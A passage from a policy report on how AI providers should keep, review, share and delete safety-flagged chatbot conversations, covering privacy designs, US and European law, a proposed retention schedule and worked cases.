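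| Destroying the key | Provider | Provider, until deletion | Everything, until deletion | Everything before deletion, nothing readable after |

### Where the designs fall short

Even without a store of readable records, software still has to read the text to detect misuse. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that a promise that employees can't see the text doesn't cover the company's systems. An intruder who takes over the monitoring software can read whatever it reads. As of early September, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit of its design. Gogia thinks these systems are perfectly feasible and that the hard part is verifying them, which seems right.

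The customer may also be the abuser. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards sends the evidence to the customer's own security team, so a front company for a hacking group would learn which behaviour set off the alert and could report that nothing was wrong. Anthropic screens customers for eligibility, still runs its real-time classifiers on this traffic, and can act against accounts. OpenAI's design handles a dishonest customer somewhat better, because OpenAI receives the category and severity directly and can act on them without the customer's cooperation.

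But OpenAI would then be acting on a classifier's flag that none of its staff can check. Human review removed nearly all the false flags in the invented example, but here only the customer could do that review, and it might not do it carefully. A customer that wants to appeal can show OpenAI the text, but it would give up some of the privacy it signed up for. The novelist, writing through an app, is in a worse position because the app's developer would receive the alert and decide whether to appeal, and could find it easier to close the novelist's account.

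Courts can also try to undo a design. In 2013 a US court ordered Lavabit, an encrypted email service, to hand over its encryption keys. The government wanted one user's data, but the keys would have exposed every user's traffic, and the owner shut the service down. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, the FBI found another way in, and no higher court ruled on whether the order was lawful. A provider that holds no key is in a stronger position than Lavabit was, but a court could still order it to change its software to collect the text from then on. Remote attestation would help, because the altered program would have a different fingerprint and users' devices could refuse to connect to it. Geofence warrants to Google ended once Location History moved onto users' phones, which suggests that a redesign can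 hold up against broad demands.

None of this yet applies to the novelist with an ordinary account. OpenAI built Private Safety Processing for eligible business and API customers, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports that it leaves data settings unchanged for people on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is also for organisations, and Anthropic already stores its consumers' conversations. Offering such systems to individuals is harder because an individual has no security team to investigate an alert, and a person who controlled the only key could destroy the evidence of a crime or lose the key with a phone. But keyed hashes and a separate key for each record need nothing from the user, so a provider could introduce both for consumers without waiting for either system.

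## What rules should govern keeping, opening and deleting flagged records?

Encryption limits who can read a flagged record, but a provider must still decide how long to keep it and what would justify opening it. Lawmakers have already set rules on both for police intelligence files and for personal data in general. The American police rules don't bind AI companies, but European data protection law does, and it gives users more rights over a flag than most of them probably realise.

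### The American rule for police intelligence files

The closest American model is 28 CFR Part 23, a federal regulation. It covers databases that police forces use to share information about suspects, if certain federal crime-control grants help pay for them. NCIRC's *28 CFR Part 23 Regulation* lets police add a person only on reasonable suspicion, which means enough facts for a trained officer to believe there is a reasonable possibility that the person is involved in a definable crime. Police can't record a person's politics, religion or associations unless these relate directly to the suspected crime.

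Officers can see an entry only if they have both a need and a right to know it for police work. The database operator must log the recipient, reason and date of each release outside the database. The operator can give an assessment to anyone who needs it to avoid imminent danger to life or property.

Under Part 23, entries last at most five years unless someone renews them. To renew an entry, a reviewer must check it against the original standard and record their name, the date and the reason for keeping it. If the review turns up an error, the operators must tell the agencies that received the entry. Deleting entries by default probably matters more than the five-year limit, because suspects can otherwise stay on file through inaction. FBI agents who closed a terrorism case had to file paperwork to remove the suspect from the watchlist, and often didn't.

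When the Justice Department revised the regulation in 1993, one commenter wanted to drop the reasonable suspicion test and admit anything "necessary and relevant to an agency's lawful purposes". The department's reply, in the Office of Justice Programs' *1993 Revision and Commentary* (1993), accepted the looser test for files that stay inside one agency. It rejected that test for a shared database, because entries could spread nationwide and their subjects couldn't see them to challenge them. It also argued that the stricter test made matches more useful because officers wouldn't waste time on vague entries, and banks' suspicious activity reports suggest that this was right.

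Part 23 doesn't bind AI providers, which aren't police forces and don't run their safety systems on these grants. It also exempts a police force's purely internal files. If the same rule applied to AI providers, it would cover a ban list shared by five companies but not a flag that stayed inside OpenAI. Stricter rules for shared records make sense, but retention limits should also cover internal files, because thieves and courts can reach them.

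The regulation also works only if someone enforces it. The police forces that used CalGang had agreed to follow Part 23, but auditors still found records that were not due to be deleted for a century.

### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds any AI provider that offers its service to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. Britain has kept a nearly identical law. Under the principle of storage limitation, a company may keep data that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. The law doesn't set a fixed period, but the company must be able to justify the one it chose. A regulator could ask Anthropic what it does with a named user's safety score in the seventh year. A company that breaches the principle can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

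The GDPR has a stricter rule for data about crime. Article 10, quoted in The DPO Centre's *Article 10*, lets a private company process data about criminal convictions and offences only under official control or where a law with suitable safeguards authorises it. A flag isn't a conviction, but the British regulator's guidance, ICO's *What is criminal offence data?*, interprets the British version to cover suspicions and allegations. Sweden's regulator agrees that no legal proceedings are needed, but expects a certain level of specificity, according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025). On that view, Article 10 would probably cover a reviewer's note that a user "is planning to kill his ex-wife", but might not cover a bare violence score of 0.7.

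If Article 10 applies, a provider needs a legal basis in national law. For ChatGPT's users in the EU, this is mostly Irish law, because OpenAI serves them from Dublin. Irish Statute Book's *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018) allows explicit consent as one basis, but accepting general terms of service is unlikely to count. OpenAI would do better to rely on another basis in the Act and show that each record is necessary.

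Sharing the records is riskier still. The ICO gives the example of a company that keeps a list of people in its industry who have criminal convictions and shares it with other firms so they can avoid hiring anyone on it. That breaches Article 10, because the company has no official authority to keep such a register. AI companies that pooled their ban lists would be listing suspicions rather than convictions, so the example doesn't settle whether they would breach Article 10 too, but they would need a good argument for treating their list differently.

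Users also have rights against the company, which are listed in CNPD's *CHAPTER III*. They can ask for a copy of their data, have mistakes corrected, object to the processing and sometimes demand erasure. A company that corrects or erases a record generally has to tell everyone it gave the record to. If software alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on users, they can challenge it and ask for a person to review it. Losing a free chatbot account may not be serious enough, but losing an account that a developer's business depends on might be.

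These rights have exceptions for legal claims and for preventing crime, and a provider will invoke those exceptions when a flag concerns violence. No European court appears to have ruled on a chatbot's safety flags. Still, a European novelist can already ask a provider for any score it holds on them. An American novelist has weaker rights. State privacy laws such as California's let people ask for deletion, but companies can refuse if they need the data for security.

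### A proposed retention schedule

The retention periods below are a proposal, and no company or regulator has adopted them. They depend on a human reviewer's conclusion, because an automated flag alone is weak evidence. A "minor breach" is a broken rule with no sign of danger, such as rephrasing a refused question. A "serious threat" is a conversation that suggests the user may be planning to hurt people, or is seeking working help with a weapon or a major cyberattack.

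| Record | What the provider keeps | How long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody has reviewed | Text and score | 30 days | Covers repeated jailbreaks and campaigns lasting a few weeks |
| Flag a reviewer has cleared | Text, score and decision | 7 days after the decision | Gives a second reviewer time to catch an obvious mistake |
| Confirmed minor breach | Text, score and written decision | 6 months | Leaves time to appeal and shows whether the user repeats it |
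| Confirmed serious threat | Text with the model's replies, score, decision and account details | 1 year, renewable yearly up to 3 years | Allows comparison with a new flag and helps investigators after an attack |
| Ban-list entry | Keyed hashes, a one-word reason and an expiry date | 6 months for a minor breach, 3 years for a serious threat | Recognises a returning user without readable identifiers |

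The provider should delete a score no later than the text it describes. Otherwise the user faces an accusation that nobody can check, and Anthropic's terms could allow this for five years. Each record should also have its own deletion date, which later flags don't extend. On CalGang, new evidence could keep restarting the retention period for a person's record. Under a similar rule, a toxicologist whose questions trigger a flag every few months could stay on file for an entire career.

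Only a person should be able to confirm a flag. An AI model could help clear flags, which would spare many users from having their records read by a person. But if software could also confirm flags, a company could switch all its 30-day records to one-year records overnight.

Ban-list entries for serious threats can outlast the flagged text, but they then have the same fault as a score kept after its text is deleted. If a new account matches such an entry, the match should therefore only prompt a reviewer to look at what the account is doing. The provider shouldn't refuse the person because of the old entry alone.

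Six months is also how long the EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms to complain about a decision. The evidence for the one-year period for serious threats is weaker, and is mainly the eight months between the ban and the attack at Tumbler Ridge. A named manager should have to write down a reason for renewing such a record, as police must under Part 23. Reports of child sexual abuse material would keep their own one-year period under US law, and a legal hold would suspend deletion of the records it covers.

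The schedule deletes the separate copy and the label, but not the user's own chat history. If the novelist keeps the poisoning conversation in their account, the provider still stores it there, and its software can read it again when a new flag appears. The schedule therefore makes a bigger difference to people who delete their chats.

Under Anthropic's current terms, an automated flag alone starts the two-year retention period for text and the seven-year period for scores, and the published terms don't shorten either period if a reviewer clears the user. OpenAI sets no fixed period for flagged ChatGPT conversations. The proposal would keep nearly everyone's records for less time than either company does. But it would keep the records of the few users a reviewer considers dangerous for longer than Google Cloud's 90 days, so adopting it would mean keeping some records that Google Cloud now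 deletes.

To see the effect on the number of records stored, suppose a company flags 1,000 conversations a day and takes a week to review each one. Of each day's 1,000, its reviewers clear 900, find minor breaches in 90 and confirm serious threats in ten.

| Record | Calculation | Records held at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Awaiting review | 1,000 × 7 days | 7,000 |
| Cleared | 900 × 7 days | 6,300 |
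| Minor breaches | 90 × 182 days | About 16,400 |
| Serious threats, without renewals | 10 × 365 days | About 3,700 |
| Total | | About 33,000 |

A flat two-year period would leave the same company holding 730,000 texts. A thief who copied the smaller store would get only about 33,000, though a larger share would be about people who really were dangerous.

### Opening a record inside the company

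The provider should store flagged records apart from ordinary chats, training data and software tests. Together AI's leak came from prompts it had copied into a set of test samples. But separate storage also leaves the records already sorted for police, so it is an improvement only if the company limits what police can demand.

The first reviewer should see the conversation without the account's name or contact details. If that reviewer thinks it is serious, a second person should have to agree before anyone connects it to a name. Under this rule, the Twitter employee who looked up thousands of accounts would have needed someone else to agree each time. The rule would also prevent what happened in Sonoma County, where one sergeant entered almost all the gang records and then audited them himself.

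Two-person approval takes time, and a delay matters when someone writes at one in the morning that they have a new gun. In an emergency, a single reviewer should be able to see the user's name and act, provided a colleague checks the decision within a day.

Anthropic keeps a log that reviewers can't alter for the business conversations it stores under its 30-day rule. Every provider should keep such a log for consumer conversations too, and someone outside the safety team should read it. A routine check would have found the 65 working CalGang accounts that belonged to former employees. Providers could also show users how often staff had opened their conversations, after a delay if there was an investigation. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared five providers and found that users typically can't assess who might have access to what they wrote.

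### What to give the police on request

A provider should require a warrant for the text, the score and the reviewer's notes. A label such as "chemical weapons" reveals too much to be available with a subpoena. Companies can adopt this policy without waiting for Congress or the courts. Pfefferkorn argues that a company that publicly commits in advance to demanding a warrant sets expectations before judges have worked out how old statutes apply. OpenAI has done this for content, and could extend it to scores by adding a sentence to its definitions. A prosecutor might challenge that sentence and win, but a judge would have to decide the matter.

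The EFF wants AI companies to promise to fight bulk orders in court. For flagged records, that promise should cover any reverse request that defines its targets by the flag, such as a request for everyone in Ohio with a chemical-weapons flag this spring. Such a request treats a classifier's flag as grounds for suspicion, and most of the people it exposed would be harmless.

A company should not promise to fight every reverse warrant, because it should comply with a warrant as narrow as the one in Maine, which sought a single suspect. It will also have to comply with a broad one if it loses in court. Deleting records early protects harmless users more dependably than fighting warrants, because their records may no longer exist by the time the company has to comply.

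### Referrals and sharing

A provider should never pass on a flag to the police or a competitor unless a person has reviewed it. Even a confirmed flag shouldn't go to other companies as just a name and a label. Newham council emailed the addresses of alleged gang members to people who needed only the redacted version, and Kerr's subscribers had no way to tell a real warning from a site manager's grudge. If AI companies do exchange warnings about serious threats, the recipient should get an expiry date and enough evidence to investigate for itself, and the sender should have to tell the recipient when a flag is overturned.

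Every provider that makes referrals should publish its criteria. A reasonable test would allow a referral only if the user threatens an identifiable person or place, something in the conversation suggests intent or means, and two people agree. Publishing this much wouldn't help anyone evade the classifiers.

The criteria should also include a deadline. One Friday afternoon in August 2026, a Claude user allegedly claimed to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*. The man later told a local news site that he had been joking, and by early September police hadn't arrested him. It isn't public how long the message waited for a reviewer. Four days was dangerously slow if he was serious. If the company took its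 time because it doubted him, it is harder to justify using the law's exception, which is for emergencies that require disclosure "without delay".

When a provider refers a user to law enforcement, it should hand over the model's replies along with the user's messages. In 2026 OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly spent two months talking to ChatGPT about murdering his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. Brazilian authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. Rijo reports that the farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only his queries. If that's true, nobody deciding whether to jail him could tell whether he had proposed the violence himself or had been answering the chatbot's questions about a story. The full exchange might equally have strengthened the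 case against him.

### Notice, appeal and outside checks

Once a reviewer confirms a flag, the provider should tell the user within a week. The notice should include the conversation, the decision, the record's expiry date and a way to appeal. Latif and his fellow plaintiffs spent years contesting accusations that nobody would show them. The notice would also give users a copy of the evidence to keep after the provider deletes its own.

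Users whose flags are unreviewed or cleared shouldn't get a notice. Nearly all of them are harmless, and a message about suspected violence would cause a lot of fear for little benefit. They should be able to find out by asking.

A different reviewer should decide the appeal and consider whatever the user sends. Google refused to restore Mark's account even after he sent the police report that cleared him. If the user wins, the provider should remove the flag everywhere, including from the ban list, any training data and any contractor's copy. It should also tell the police if it had referred the user to them. OpenAI promises to reverse the enforcement action, which is not the same as removing the flag everywhere or telling the police.

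The auditors should come from outside the company and choose their own sample, because CalGang's users audited less than 1% of their own records and missed entries for babies. The sample should include both cleared and confirmed flags. To check that deletion works, auditors could plant fake flagged conversations and search for them after the deletion deadline, as Dragos planted fake credentials to find hacked companies. They should also compare some records with the original conversations, since Los Angeles officers invented evidence that looked complete on paper.

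Companies already publish some counts. OpenAI gives totals for government requests, and has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027. The promise is to share "meaningful findings", but Rijo notes that the announcement doesn't commit the company to particular figures, such as the number of bans or of referrals by country. At a minimum, each provider should publish:

- the number of people with a flagged record on the last day of the year, by type of danger
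- the share of flags that reviewers cleared
- the number of records more than a year old
- the number of reverse requests, which the EFF also wants counted separately
- the number of referrals, and what is known about how they ended

The last figure would be incomplete, since police don't always report back. But it would be the first public evidence of how often a provider's most serious flags are right.

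### The novelist under these rules

Suppose a classifier flags the novelist's questions about poison on 10 December 2026. A reviewer opens the conversation a week later without seeing the novelist's name, finds eleven chapters about a village doctor, and clears the flag. The company deletes the record on 24 December, years earlier than Anthropic's current terms require.

The conversation stays in the novelist's account, and the spouse's lawyer might still obtain it in a custody dispute. But there would be no company label marking it as dangerous for the lawyer to produce. If detectives asked in March for everyone flagged over poisons, the company would have nothing about the novelist to give them.

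A stricter reviewer might decide that rephrasing a refused question as fiction was a minor breach. The novelist would then get a notice and could send the manuscript with an appeal. Even without an appeal, the record would be deleted by the end of June 2027.

One drawback of these rules is that the company keeps no record of having cleared the novelist, so the sequel could trigger another flag and a stranger would read that draft too. The company could offer to keep a record of a favourable decision if the novelist agreed, though some writers would rather have no file at all.

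### A user who plans an attack over four months

Suppose a man sacked from a warehouse plans to attack it in late June. In March he asks how earlier workplace attackers got past security. The classifier flags the question, but a reviewer decides that a journalist might ask the same thing and clears him. A week later the company deletes the record.

In April he asks when the shifts change at the warehouse and which doors are unlocked. The reviewer can't tell whether he is planning a burglary, a protest or nothing much, and records a minor breach. The company sends him a notice and keeps the record until October. In May he asks for the fastest way to buy a rifle, and the new flag brings up the April record. Two reviewers see that he has asked about both a specific place and a gun, and agree that this is a serious threat. The company bans him and calls the police. In early June he opens another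 account with the same phone number. Its keyed hash matches the stored one, and a reviewer passes the new messages to the police as well.

The rules worked here because the April reviewer recorded a breach. If that reviewer had cleared the man and he had deleted his chats, the company would have kept nothing from March or April. The May reviewer would have seen a question about rifles from a man with no history and might well have cleared him again, so the schedule could have led to deaths. If the company had kept flagged text for two years, the same reviewer could have read all three conversations together.

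The case is plausible. A 16-year-old in Finland who stabbed three classmates in May 2025 had spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan, according to ASIS International, a security industry association.

To close this gap, the company would have to keep the files of everyone its reviewers cleared. In the earlier invented example, they cleared 18 planners and about 99,000 harmless people, so the company would keep about 5,500 files on people who had done nothing for each file on a missed planner. The old file would help only if the planner triggered another flag and the next reviewer read the first conversation differently than the previous reviewer had.

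Those odds favour deleting cleared flags in general, but they are less clear for violence alone. A company could reasonably keep cleared violence flags for 90 days instead of seven, which would have preserved both earlier conversations in this example. It should first show, from its own confirmed cases, how often an earlier cleared flag would have changed the decision. No provider has published that figure, though OpenAI and Anthropic should be able to calculate it.

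### Objections

An attacker who knows the deletion schedule can work around it, for instance by asking one question every five weeks and deleting each chat. Publishing the storage periods makes this easier. But someone that careful could also run a freely downloadable model on their own computer, or use a service whose owner can't read the conversation. The second part of Christakis's study describes one such service, a WhatsApp mode Meta launched in May 2026 that processes chats with Meta AI inside hardware the company can't see into. Longer storage mostly catches people who are patient but not very careful. Some attackers are like that, so shorter storage does miss some, but fewer than the workaround alone would suggest.

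The objection about notice is stronger, because a planner who learns that a company has flagged him may switch to another chatbot, hide his plans better or bring them forward. For serious threats, the provider should therefore be able to delay notice for 30 days, and longer if the police give a written reason. OpenAI already does something similar with government demands, notifying the user after a gag order expires.

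With minor breaches, the provider doesn't yet know of any reason to keep the flag secret, and delaying every notice would leave thousands of harmless people unable to appeal. Banned users find out anyway when they next try to log in. A few people will misuse the warning, but it may deter others, though there is no good evidence on how many.

Victims and people appealing a ban could lose evidence when a provider deletes records. The schedule handles appeals fairly well because the provider keeps the text for longer than the normal appeal period and until any appeal ends, and the user also has a copy.

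This rule is less favorable to victims. Had OpenAI followed it in June 2025 and classed the Tumbler Ridge account as a serious threat, it would have kept the file until June 2026. The attack came in February and the first families sued in April, so OpenAI would still have had the file, and a legal hold would then have prevented its deletion. If OpenAI had classed the account as a minor breach instead, it would have deleted the file in December 2025, two months before the shooting. A provider could exploit this by downgrading cases that might embarrass it. That is another reason to have outside auditors recheck decisions, and to treat any ban for violence as a serious threat when setting how long to keep the record.

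Courts and police can also stop deletion once they know which records they need. The EFF accepts that tailored orders to preserve evidence are common in lawsuits. It objected to the order in the New York Times case because that order covered millions of users without a reasonable basis for expecting to find evidence. By contrast, a hold on two accounts after a shooting is tailored.

The hardest objection is that financial penalties could lead companies to keep or delete flags for reasons that have little to do with preventing an attack. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that Florida's attorney general wants a law imposing heavy fines and payments to victims on companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. A company facing such penalties might keep every flag for a decade to prove its diligence, or keep as little as it could so that no plaintiff could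 find a warning it had ignored.

Some lawyers want clearer reporting duties. In *Closing the Reporting Gap*, Van Dort (2026) argues for a legal framework for reporting serious online threats. Van Dort starts from the fact that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the Tumbler Ridge posts and the company still didn't report them. Diab replies in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that AI providers lack the context to tell when a threat is real.

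What the police knew about the shooter supports both sides. They had detained her for assessment under mental health law more than once and, after a resident petitioned, had returned guns taken from the home, according to reporting quoted by PERF (2026), an American police research group. PERF concludes that spotting threats will be much easier than deciding what to do about them. A report from OpenAI would have gone to officers who had the context that Diab finds missing at AI companies, which is a reason to refer the most serious cases. It is a weaker reason to impose a general duty to report, because these officers already had warnings and hadn't found an effective way to act on them.

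### What the law would have to change

Providers could adopt nearly all of these rules voluntarily, because they control their own storage, reviewers, notices and published figures. A company that already deletes ordinary chats after 30 days can also delete flagged ones on a schedule. But a provider can drop a voluntary promise by revising its privacy policy, and some of the protections need legislation.

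Congress should first amend the Stored Communications Act to state that it covers chatbots, which isn't certain after Judge Corley's ruling in December 2026, and that safety scores and reviewers' notes count as content. The People-First Chatbot Act, which two House Democrats introduced in July 2026, would provide some of this protection. According to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that helped write the model bill behind it, the bill would stop companies from giving law enforcement access to chat logs without a warrant, and would let users see and delete the logs and personal data a company keeps. Lawmakers would need to name scores explicitly, or police could argue that a score isn't a chat log. They would also need to keep an exception for emergencies, so that a provider could still call the police about a man with a rifle and a named target. The right to delete needs an exception for confirmed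 serious threats too, because otherwise that man could erase his own flagged record.

Legislators should also protect companies that follow a published deletion schedule. US courts already can't penalise a party for losing electronic evidence unless it had a duty to preserve it, which normally begins when a lawsuit is under way or reasonably expected. A statute could add that deleting a record on time isn't evidence of negligence. In exchange, companies would remain liable for ignoring their own referral criteria or referring someone recklessly. Without liability for reckless referrals, lawmakers would repeat the mistake they made with banks, which face heavy penalties for reporting too little but none for reporting too much.

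Canada is moving towards longer retention. Bill C-34 would require some online services to preserve content that incites violence or terrorism for one year after removing it (DLA Piper, 2026). The requirement covers a narrow class of content, and one year is close to the period this report proposes for serious threats. It would be a problem if lawmakers or cautious companies applied the same period to every flag, including those that a reviewer had cleared.

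European law is mostly adequate, but regulators should say whether Article 10 covers a safety score, a reviewer's note or neither. Ireland's regulator is best placed to start, since OpenAI serves its EU users from Ireland. If AI companies in any country begin to share ban lists, legislators should apply the core of Part 23 to those lists from the first day: a standard for adding names, a log of every recipient, a duty to pass on corrections, and deletion unless someone signs a reason to keep the name.
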